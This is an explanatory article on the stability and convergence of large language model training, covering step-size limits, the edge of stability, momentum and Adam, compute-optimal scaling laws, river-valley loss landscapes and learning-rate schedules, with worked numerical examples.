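# Does training larger AI models converge or become unstable?

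## What training at scale is, and four meanings of stability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random and become useful through a long series of small corrections called training. Developers keep making these networks larger and training them on more text of more kinds. Whether training "converges" or "becomes unstable" as it grows depends on which of four things people mean by those words. The model's errors can grow out of control during training. The parameters can keep changing without ever settling, or they can settle on different values each time a model is trained. A large model can also behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones.

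### What happens in a training run

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these lists in turn. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) writes each layer as an update that adds a correction to the old list. Part of the correction comes from attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model has one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

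The loss measures how good those probabilities were. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 250,000 would have a loss of about 12.4. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard pretraining metric. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

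To lower the loss, the computer works out its slope with respect to every parameter (together these slopes form the gradient) and moves each parameter a short way downhill. This is gradient descent:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. Calculating the slope over all the text before every step would take far too much computation, so each step estimates it from a sample called a batch. The estimate is right only on average, and it is noisier when the batch is small.

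*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a current example of large-scale training, a set of six open models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, and its pretraining took 1.1 million steps. Each step used 2,432 passages of 8,192 tokens, or about 20 million tokens, for a total of 21.9 trillion. The learning rate peaked at 0.00015.

All of this is pretraining, in which the model predicts text that already exists. Reinforcement learning usually comes later, often after a round of training on worked examples. In the version van Duijn and colleagues describe for mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. The training data now comes from the model itself, so it changes whenever the model does. Pretraining lacks this feedback, which is one reason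 to be careful about applying conclusions from one stage to the other.

### How long a step can be

The most basic way for training to fail is for the steps to be too long, and one parameter is enough to show it. Suppose the loss is a parabola, ½hx², with its minimum at x = 0. The number h is the curvature, which says how quickly the slope steepens as x moves away from the minimum. The slope at x is hx, so one step of gradient descent gives

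new x = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

Every step multiplies the distance to the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive learning rate means η must be below 2/h. With h = 10 the limit is 0.2. Here is what happens on either side of it, starting from x = 1:

| Learning rate | Factor | x after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Distance after 10 steps |
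|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.001 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | 0.35 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 2.6 |

All three runs overshoot the minimum at each step. At learning rates of 0.15 and 0.19, each overshoot is smaller than the last, so x converges, though slowly at 0.19. At 0.21, each overshoot is a tenth larger than the last, so x diverges and is nearly 14,000 from the minimum after 100 steps.

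With many parameters the curvature differs by direction, and the steepest direction sets the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, work through a bowl with curvature 20 one way and 1 the other. The limit is 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09 gradient descent converges in both directions. At 0.11 it still converges along the shallow direction but diverges along the steep one, so the run as a whole diverges. The curvature in the steepest direction is known as the sharpness. (Formally, it is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.)

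A learning rate small enough for the steep directions therefore makes needlessly slow progress in the shallow ones, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains. AdamW, a very common optimiser in large-scale training, partly addresses this by giving each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average, so parameters with large gradients take shorter steps relative to their gradients. It also smooths the gradient over recent steps and shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). In the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* run, the shrinkage at the peak learning rate was about nine parts in a million per step, which is enough for the influence of an old value to fade within roughly a tenth of the 1.1-million-step run.

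AdamW rescales each parameter's update separately, so it can't fully correct for a steep direction that involves many parameters at once. Partly for that reason, researchers have turned to optimisers that treat whole matrices of parameters together. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that one of these, Muon, has already been used in trillion-parameter pretraining.

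On a parabola the curvature never changes, so gradient descent either converges or blows up exponentially, except when the learning rate is exactly 2/h, as *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) points out. A real network's sharpness changes as its parameters move. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent on real networks typically runs with the sharpness at or just above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, while the loss keeps falling over the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability. The 2/h condition is therefore much better at predicting when instability begins than what happens afterwards.

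### The scaling law and compute-optimal training

A separate body of work ignores the individual steps and asks only where the loss ends up. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted their final losses with a short formula:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for an ideal model because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. The exponents a and b determine how quickly each one shrinks as N and D grow.

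Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from one of the original plots, and got

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refitted formula can be applied to two models from Hoffmann's paper. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the two took about the same amount of compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13 = 2.00 for Gopher and 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 for Chinchilla, which is 1.97 when the terms are added before rounding. The difference is only 0.03, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%.

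Training is compute-optimal when no other split of the same compute between model size and data would give a lower loss. With N × D fixed, making the model 1% larger means training on about 1% fewer tokens, so at the best split a 1% increase in either must lower the loss by the same amount. Under the refitted formula, 1% more parameters or 1% more tokens would each have lowered Chinchilla's loss by about 0.0003, so its split was almost exactly optimal. For Gopher, 1% more tokens would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters, so the model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

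The usual rule of thumb from this is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's fitted formula implied about 70, which conflicted with the other two methods in the same paper. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the conflict to the fitting procedure, which averaged the errors when it should have summed them and stopped before the optimiser had converged. Their refit gives a ratio of about 20.

Researchers still disagree about whether 20 tokens per parameter remains the best ratio at larger compute budgets. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are about 1/3, which would mean that model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute and that the best ratio never changes. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best ratio falls as compute rises. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times beyond its data, its formula gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while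 the standard formula fitted to the same runs gives about 380. Both papers draw on a set of runs called Farseer, so a difference in data can't fully explain the disagreement. Lavie and colleagues warn that the exponents depend on how people prepare the data and train the network, and that even the shape of the formula may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. It seems safest to treat the formula as a good summary of the runs it was fitted to, and to trust it less the further it is extrapolated beyond them.

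Compute-optimal also doesn't mean best, because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter considers only training compute, and a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it. The 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter, and the 3.7-billion one on about 5,800, both far more than the rule recommends.

### Four things "stable" can mean

The parabola and the scaling law answer different questions, and neither covers everything that people mean by stability. It helps to keep four meanings apart:

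- The run does not diverge. The loss may jump for a while (a loss spike), but it never climbs away for good.
- The run settles. The loss levels off and the parameters stop moving, or nearly so.
- Repeated runs agree. Training again with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, gives much the same model.
- Larger models continue the trend of smaller ones, so that a curve fitted to small runs predicts the big one.

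Even a system with one parameter can have some of these kinds of stability and lack others. Farid uses the loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has two equally good minima, at u = 1 and u = −1, with a hump between them. The curvature at each minimum is 2, so the learning rate limit from the 2/h condition is 1.

With a learning rate of 0.5, well inside the limit, a run that starts at u = 0.5 settles at 1, and a run that starts at −0.5 settles at −1. Both reach zero loss, but at different parameter values. A claim that repeated runs agree must therefore specify what is being compared.

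At a learning rate of 1.05, just past the limit, a run on a parabola would diverge. Here the run from u = 0.5 stays bounded but never settles. It ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 1.09, because the sides of the valley are not a perfect parabola and the overshoots stop growing. The outcome also depends on the starting point. From u = 2, the same learning rate gives −4.3, then about 75, and the run diverges. Near a learning rate of 1.6, Farid finds that the motion becomes chaotic and jumps between the two valleys.

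Real runs can also stay bounded without settling, sometimes on purpose. The K2 Team held the learning rate at its peak until the end of pretraining for every model except the smallest, instead of lowering it gradually as is common. At that setting, the parameters are still changing when pretraining stops. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team averaged six checkpoints spaced 5,000 steps apart and started the next stage from that average. They lowered the learning rate only during that next stage.

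The toy loss has no larger version, so it can't illustrate the trend across sizes, but the scaling law can. The formula doesn't include the values of the parameters, so two runs could end with entirely different parameters and both fall exactly on the curve. A smooth trend is therefore no evidence that repeated runs agree. A smooth trend in the loss also doesn't guarantee a smooth trend in anything else. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recovered a scaling law for the loss from models as small as 4 million parameters, given enough tuning. It also cites an earlier study, by Lourie and others, in which performance improved reliably with scale on as few as 39% of the tasks used to test finished models.

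## How gradient descent keeps going at the limit of stability

A neural network can keep improving for thousands of steps at the edge of stability, with its sharpness hovering around 2/η, because overshooting moves the parameters towards regions where the loss curves less. This can't happen on a parabola, where the curvature is constant.

### One cycle, step by step

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) tracked a small image-classifying transformer as it trained on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Every step used the gradient over all the training images (full-batch training), so there was no sampling noise. The learning rate η was 0.01, so the stability limit, 2/η, was a sharpness of 200.

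The sharpness rose at first, reaching 200 at around step 2,900. This rise is called progressive sharpening, and it happens in most networks that people have tested. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to bounce along the steepest direction, each swing larger than the last, as on a parabola. The swings soon grew large enough to push the loss up.

On a parabola, the swings would have kept growing and the run would have failed. In this run, the sharpness quickly fell below 200, the swings shrank, and the loss came back down. Then the sharpness started to rise again, and similar cycles continued for the rest of training. The loss often rose over a few steps but fell over hundreds.

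Around step 3,600, a second direction reached the limit, and the parameters began to oscillate along both. Usually, several directions are at the limit at once. Their oscillations then affect one another and are often chaotic, but the curvature in each of these directions still stays close to 2/η.

### Why overshooting lowers the sharpness

The usual analysis approximates the loss near a point by its slope and curvature. This approximation is a parabola, so its curvature can't change. In 2023 Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee showed that adding the third-order term is enough to explain the fall in sharpness.

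Let w be the centre of the oscillation, u the steepest direction, and x the current displacement along it. Write S for the sharpness and ∇ for a gradient. The gradient at the displaced point is then

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

Gradient descent moves against all three terms. The first is the ordinary slope at the centre, which drives progress. The second points back across the valley and changes sign with x, so it produces the bouncing. The third contains x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so its effect doesn't cancel from one swing to the next. Moving against ∇S reduces sharpness, so each step includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness, of size ½ηx².

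A loss with two parameters makes the feedback easy to see. Take L = ½yx² − y, where y is the curvature in the x direction. The −y term rewards higher curvature, so it stands in for progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is y = 20, and each step of gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − 0.1y)x

new y = y + 0.1(1 − ½x²)

At y = 21 the swings grow by a tenth per step, and at y = 19 they shrink by a tenth. While x is close to 0, y rises by about 0.1 per step. With a swing of 2, y falls by 0.1 per step, and with a swing of 4 it falls by 0.7. The sharpness in real runs tends to climb slowly and drop fast because small swings hardly affect the curvature and large ones cut it sharply.

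The same approximation explains the bumps in the loss. A displacement x across a valley of curvature S adds ½Sx² to the loss, which equals x²/η at the edge of stability, where S = 2/η. The loss goes up because the parameters are partway up the valley wall, even while the centre of the oscillation is still moving downhill.

Damian and co-authors also proved that gradient descent follows this pattern under certain conditions, which *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) restates. Only one direction may be at the limit, and the curvature in every other direction must stay clearly below it. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps. Real networks often violate the first condition by having more than one direction at the limit.

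### The catapult

If a run starts with a learning rate well above the limit, or someone raises it that high partway through, the loss jumps, and training may then reach a flatter region and continue from there. Aitor Lewkowycz and others named this the catapult in 2020. When one direction is at the limit, ordinary training resembles a series of small catapults.

About the simplest network that does this has two layers with one weight each, u and v, and should output zero when its input is 1. Its loss is ½(uv)². The quantity u² + v² equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero, and it stays fairly close to it in the run below. The learning rate is 0.1, so the limit is again 20, and the run starts above it:

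| Step | Loss | u² + v² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 22.3 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 15.9 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 12.6 |

The loss rises almost eighteenfold in five steps. By then the growing swings have reduced the curvature to below 20, and the run converges with about half its initial curvature.

The catapult makes 2/η a poor predictor of outright failure, but it doesn't make arbitrarily large steps safe. In this network each step changes u² + v² by η(uv)² × (η(u² + v²) − 4). The change is negative only while the learning rate times the curvature is below 4. Above that, the swings increase the curvature and worsen the instability. The threshold of 4 is specific to this loss, and real networks can tolerate more. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues,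 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the learning rate had to reach as much as 40 divided by the sharpness before the loss began to rise, during a phase when the sharpness was falling anyway.

### Averaging out the oscillation

Predicting every swing is close to hopeless when several directions interact. Cohen and colleagues predict the average path instead, and this turns out to be much easier. In the three-term formula above, x averages to zero, so the bouncing term drops out. The average of x² isn't zero, so the push towards lower sharpness remains. If V is the average of x², the averaged path follows

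dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½V∇S)

Without the second term, this would be gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The central flow is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. While the sharpness is below 2/η, gradient descent does not oscillate, so V is zero and the penalty vanishes.

At the edge, V has to be just large enough to cancel progressive sharpening. With one direction at the limit, this gives

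V = 2⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The numerator measures how strongly ordinary descent would raise the sharpness. In the two-parameter example, V is 2, so the typical swing is about 1.4, the size at which y stops changing.

The loss along the central flow never rises, so the averaged run makes steady progress even though the actual loss curve is jagged. This progress is slower than under plain gradient flow because part of each step goes into holding the sharpness down. The learning rate sets both the run's speed and which parameter values it can stay near, since doubling the learning rate halves the permitted sharpness. Two runs that differ only in learning rate can therefore end up with different models.

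In tests on six kinds of network, using part of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task, the central flow generally stayed close to the real path through parameter space and predicted the size of the oscillations. It did worse with large learning rates, with networks containing abrupt changes of slope, and with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. At very large learning rates, real training sometimes diverged explosively midway, which the central flow never does. Its derivation assumes that the sharpness stays at or below 2/η, as it does in successful runs, so it can't predict when a run will fail.

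Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, drops that assumption. The model has three linked equations, for the centre of the oscillation, its direction, and its size x. The centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing, and the direction turns towards the steepest one. The size follows

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so it grows when the sharpness is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. Nothing in the equations caps the sharpness. It returns to 2/η because larger swings change the average gradient, as in the third-order argument.

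The two models behave differently when a run first reaches the edge of stability. The central flow holds the sharpness at 2/η immediately. In Edge Flow, as in real gradient descent, the swings start tiny and take time to grow, so the sharpness overshoots before they can pull it back, and the loss spikes when they do. Marion reduced the spike in Edge Flow by taking finer steps for the centre, or by starting with slightly larger swings so that the correction began sooner. The second result suggests that adding a little noise along the steepest direction might also reduce the spike in real training, but so far the evidence comes from full-batch runs on small subsets of CIFAR-10, one of them with only 400 images.

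### Mini-batches, momentum and Adam

Language models train on batches, so their gradients are noisy, and this changes where the sharpness levels off. Noise keeps kicking the parameters sideways across the valley. If the sharpness sat exactly at 2/η, nothing would damp those kicks and the swings would keep growing. The balance therefore has to lie a little lower, where each swing shrinks slightly before the next kick arrives. If σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction, the balance falls below 2/η by about

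ησ² / (2V)

This is a rearranged form of the result that Liao and colleagues derive. Halving the batch doubles σ², so it should double the gap.

Experiments on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images tested this with a stability limit of 200. In a simple fully connected network, the sharpness settled at about 208 with full-batch training and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, a design made for images, it settled at 202 and 131. As batches grew, the gap shrank somewhat faster than predicted, in proportion to the batch size to the power −1.27 rather than −1. The finding that smaller batches lead to flatter regions seems solid. The size of the effect is less certain, because the formula treats the shape of the loss as constant once the run has levelled off, and the predicted value depends heavily on a quantity that is hard to measure.

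Momentum also changes how much curvature training can tolerate, and the direction of the change depends on batch size. In its "heavy-ball" form, the optimiser adds a fraction β of its previous update direction to each new gradient. At the edge, full-batch gradients along the steepest direction alternate in sign and partly cancel. With β = 0.9, the accumulated push is 1/1.9 of a single gradient, so training stays stable at up to 1.9 times as much curvature. Random noise doesn't alternate like this, and momentum amplifies it. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that with small batches, momentum lowers the curvature at which training levels off, as if the learning rate were η/(1 − β), which is ten times larger when β = 0.9.

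Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. In plain mini-batch training, it levels off near 2/η even when the ordinary sharpness is well below that. With momentum of 0.9, the plateau rose from about 0.2/η for small batches to 3.8/η for large ones. To check whether these plateaus were real stability limits, runs were restarted from saved checkpoints with a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or (in the small-batch regime) more momentum. The runs catapulted and then levelled off again near the new plateau. These experiments all used image classification with a squared-error loss, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

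Adam, the basis of AdamW, uses momentum in a slightly different form. It averages recent gradients instead of adding them up, with a weight β1 on the old average. An average of gradients that flip sign every step has only (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) of the size of one gradient, so the tolerable curvature rises by the inverse of that fraction. With weight decay γ, Kalra and colleagues derive the limit

(2/η − γ) × (1 + β1)/(1 − β1)

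For the common setting β1 = 0.9, the last factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1, the limit is (2,000 − 0.1) × 19, or about 37,998. Without weight decay it would be 38,000, so weight decay has almost no direct effect on this limit.

| Method | Curvature limit or plateau | With momentum of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, full batch | 2/η | no momentum |
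| Heavy-ball momentum, large batches | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η |
| Nesterov momentum (a variant that looks one step ahead), large batches | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | about 1.36/η |
| Either kind of momentum, small batches | 2(1 − β)/η | 0.2/η |
| Adam with weight decay | (2/η − γ)(1 + β1)/(1 − β1) | 19 × (2/η − γ) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. It applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each parameter by its recent gradient size, and its derivation assumes a noiseless parabola and a fixed rescaling.

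The rescaling also gives Adam a second way to stabilise itself. Large swings produce large gradients, which raise the running average that Adam divides by and so shorten its steps. Cohen and colleagues worked this out for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. The push towards flatter regions still mattered. When they removed it from their equations, the path went into sharper regions, where the steps had to be smaller, and the loss fell more slowly in the long run. Oscillating at the edge can therefore also help training, by steering it towards regions where longer steps are possible.

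### Measuring sharpness in a 7-billion-parameter model

Most earlier studies of sharpness used networks of around 10 million parameters. The standard way to measure sharpness requires repeated Hessian-vector products, sometimes hundreds, and the fast attention code in large models often doesn't support the second derivatives needed to compute them.

Kalra and colleagues instead measure critical sharpness. They take the update that the optimiser is about to make and find the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest learning rate at which that update would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c.

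Finding it only requires calculating the loss at a few points along one line. Each calculation takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the batch without computing a gradient. The search starts from the previous estimate and doubles or halves it until the answer lies between some value and twice that value, which usually takes one or two passes. Four more passes, each halving the interval, reduce the relative error to about 1/16, for a total of five or six passes.

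For gradient descent on a locally parabolic loss, the critical sharpness is a weighted average of the curvatures in all directions, with more weight on directions in which the gradient is large. It can therefore never exceed the ordinary sharpness, and it may miss a direction of high curvature if the current update barely moves along it. In one full-batch test on a small network, the ordinary sharpness rose steadily while the critical sharpness stayed nearly flat and then jumped to the limit. The two followed each other well in a language model of about 100 million parameters, trained with AdamW. There, the ordinary sharpness, adjusted for Adam's rescaling, rose to the limit and hovered around it, while the critical sharpness levelled off slightly lower.

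The largest test used checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's critical sharpness dropped early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and kept rising through a further stage on 50 billion tokens of more selective data. This was the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale in realistic language-model training.

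These measurements don't show that OLMo-2 reached the edge of stability. They used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training, and the limit depends on batch size. The researchers also had to reconstruct Adam's running averages by computing 100 steps of gradients at each checkpoint without changing its parameters. OLMo-2's learning rate fell for almost all of training, so the limit rose roughly fivefold over pretraining. The rise in sharpness is consistent with a model tracking that limit, but it would look much the same in a model that stayed some way below it. A run with a constant learning rate, as most of the *K2-Horizon* models had, would be a cleaner test.

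### Why sharpness rises at all

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at the limit, but not why it rises to that point. In the two-parameter example, the rise comes from a term added by hand. Cohen and colleagues describe progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained, and their method takes it as given. Researchers have reproduced it in some simplified models. A general explanation would have to connect it to the network's layers and training data, but the central flow treats the loss as a black box.

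Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, comes at the problem from another direction. For full-batch gradient descent, add up the squared lengths of all the steps and call the total E. The average curvature along the steps, with longer steps counting for more, is then exactly

2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss)/E

If the learning rate is 0.01 and the loss falls by 2 in total, an E of 0.4 gives an average curvature of 190, close to the limit of 200. As E grows, the average must approach 200, wherever the run started.

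But E only becomes that large if the parameters move much more than the fall in loss requires. A run that descended smoothly with the same fall in loss would have an E of about 0.02, and the formula would give an average close to zero. So the identity shows that if a run keeps moving a lot while the loss barely falls, the average must be near 2/η. It doesn't explain why neural networks train this way instead of settling in a flat valley, or estimate how long they stay near the limit. That seems to leave the original question about progressive sharpening mostly unanswered.

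Existing theory also does not fully cover large models. The proofs that cover noise apply to plain gradient descent with one unstable direction and for a limited time. The accurate numerical predictions come from small networks without noise, because simulating the central flow for a large network would take too much computation. Cohen and colleagues see no evidence that size changes the basic behaviour, and they point to the same oscillations in larger image and translation models. Their view is reasonable and fits the OLMo-2 measurements. But no result so far guarantees that a model with billions of parameters, trained with AdamW on noisy batches, will always recover after crossing its limit.

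## How complex data shapes the loss surface

A language model can train stably even when its loss has no minimum to converge to. Suppose the context fully determines the next token, and the model must choose between two candidates. If the correct candidate's logit exceeds the other's by z, the loss is ln(1 + e^−z), which is 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10. Increasing z always lowers the loss, so no finite z is best, although the slope soon becomes tiny. Weight decay would eventually stop z from growing by pulling the weights back. If the two candidates are equally likely, the average loss has its minimum where their logits are equal. Ordinary text contains tokens of both kinds and many in between.

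### Steep walls and a gently sloping floor

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li et al., 2024) compares the resulting loss surface to a river valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Formally, the river is a curve along which the gradient points in the direction of least curvature. Training makes lasting progress by moving along the river, while bouncing between the walls temporarily raises the loss.

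They derive this shape from an artificial language of cities and their residents' names. Each city has its own distribution of names, and the model has a separate logit for every pair of city and name. At the logits that minimize the loss, the curvature of a city's loss, summed over all directions, is 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. If a city's residents are split evenly between two names, the curvature is 0.5. If 99% share one name and 1% have the other, it is about 0.02, roughly 25 times lower. The steep walls therefore come from cities where names are hard to predict, and the flatter floor comes from cities where almost everyone has the same name.

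To test this on a real network, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences naming the residents of such cities. One run kept the learning rate constant and the other lowered it. Lowering it helped more in cities with more uncertain names (a rank correlation of 0.39), while the constant rate did slightly better in cities with predictable names. The correlation is moderate, and a real network doesn't have a separate parameter for each fact, so the link between uncertainty and steepness is less certain in ordinary pretraining than in the toy language.

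There is more direct evidence for the valley shape. Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along a straight line between its checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle and rose again, as it would if the checkpoints were on opposite walls of a valley. When they lowered the learning rate over the same stretch of training, the loss along the line fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

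### Why developers hold the learning rate and then cut it

A two-parameter loss shows what this shape means for the learning rate:

loss = c(y) + ½ax²

Here y is the position along the floor, x is the displacement up the wall, and a is the wall's curvature. Liu and Hu (2025), in *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, study a version in which a varies along the river, but a constant is enough here. If the gradient in the x direction carries noise of variance s², each step shrinks x by a factor of 1 − ηa and adds a fresh random kick. The variance V of x settles where these effects balance:

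V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²s²

Solving for V and multiplying by ½a gives the average excess loss across the valley:

excess = ηs² / (2(2 − ηa)), or about ηs²/4 for small steps

The curvature drops out of the approximation, because a steeper wall keeps x closer to the bottom but makes each unit of displacement cost more. Cutting the learning rate tenfold cuts the excess about tenfold. With many wall directions the excesses add up, and Wen and colleagues prove that the total is proportional to the learning rate. (Their theorem has a constant of ½ where this calculation gives ¼.)

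Progress along the floor is also proportional to the learning rate, so a smaller rate lowers the excess but slows the journey. Take a = 10, s² = 100 and c(y) = 3 − 0.1y, with a run that starts on the river. The average losses are:

| Learning rate | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 3.06 | 2.26 |
| 0.001 throughout | 3.01 | 2.93 |
| 0.01, then 0.001 for the last 500 steps | 3.06 | 2.07 |

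After 2,000 steps, the run with the lower learning rate has the lower loss, even though it has travelled only a tenth as far. Anyone comparing the loss curves at that point would pick the wrong learning rate. Cutting the learning rate late in training slightly reduces the distance travelled but removes most of the excess loss.

The warmup-stable-decay schedule follows this pattern. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and then falls quickly. The older cosine schedule lowers it gradually from the start, so developers must choose the length of the run in advance. With a constant rate, they can train for as long as they like and branch off a finished model whenever they need one.

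Wen and colleagues tested a variant that returns to the high learning rate after each decay, on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. A single run produced models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, each with a loss within 0.006 of that from a separate cosine run of the same length. Varying the decay between 8% and 12% of training hardly changed the results. Starting the decay just after a loss spike typically raised the final loss by 0.01 or more.

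Averaging checkpoints can also cancel the bouncing, which helps explain why the K2 Team could average six checkpoints from a run at a constant learning rate. In *Through the River*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied schedule-free AdamW, an optimiser that builds averaging into every step. They took checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model and trained them briefly with ordinary AdamW and a falling learning rate. This sharply reduced the loss if the model had previously trained with ordinary AdamW but barely changed it after schedule-free training, which suggests that the schedule-free model was already close to the river. With poorly chosen momentum, however, the added training also lowered the loss of the schedule-free runs.

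On a parabola, averaged momentum raises the largest stable learning rate by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β). In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove that this gain carries over to full-batch training in a river valley. When the river is very flat and bends slowly, most of the speedup from momentum comes from the larger steps it allows.

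All these proofs assume a clear gap between steep and flat directions, and most assume a one-dimensional river. Liu and Hu warn that steep and flat directions may not separate so clearly in real networks. The river-valley picture explains the shape of loss curves well, but a large model's loss surface may not be a valley everywhere.

### Always another pattern to learn

In the toy language every city is equally common, but in real text some patterns are far rarer than others. A pattern that appears in one token per million contributes very little to the average gradient, however useful it is when it appears. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) builds a theory of scaling laws on this fact.

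They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the k-th most common is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + α), and that each saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies. After a model has learned the first n, its reducible loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the rest, which is roughly

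1/n^α

With α = 0.4, doubling the number of quanta learned cuts the reducible loss by 24%. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, each doubling multiplies the required training steps by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. Because there is always another, rarer pattern to learn, the loss falls as a power law with no natural stopping point.

A model of fixed size can lower its loss only so far, because it has room for a limited number of quanta. The scaling law fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues also implies a limit, since its model-size term stays the same however much data the model sees. But the loss approaches that limit slowly, and in practice a run like Chinchilla's ends when the budget runs out. For that model, the formula puts the loss due to limited training data at about 0.08, and ten times more data would still leave 0.03.

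Michaud and colleagues first checked the theory on data built to satisfy it. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rates.

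The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia family of open models, the loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, except in the largest model tested, which departed from the trend. Under the theory, that exponent implies that the frequencies of quanta fall with a slope of −1.08. To estimate the slope, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, on the assumption that tokens with similar gradients use the same skill. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of all at once, so each of those tokens would have to depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

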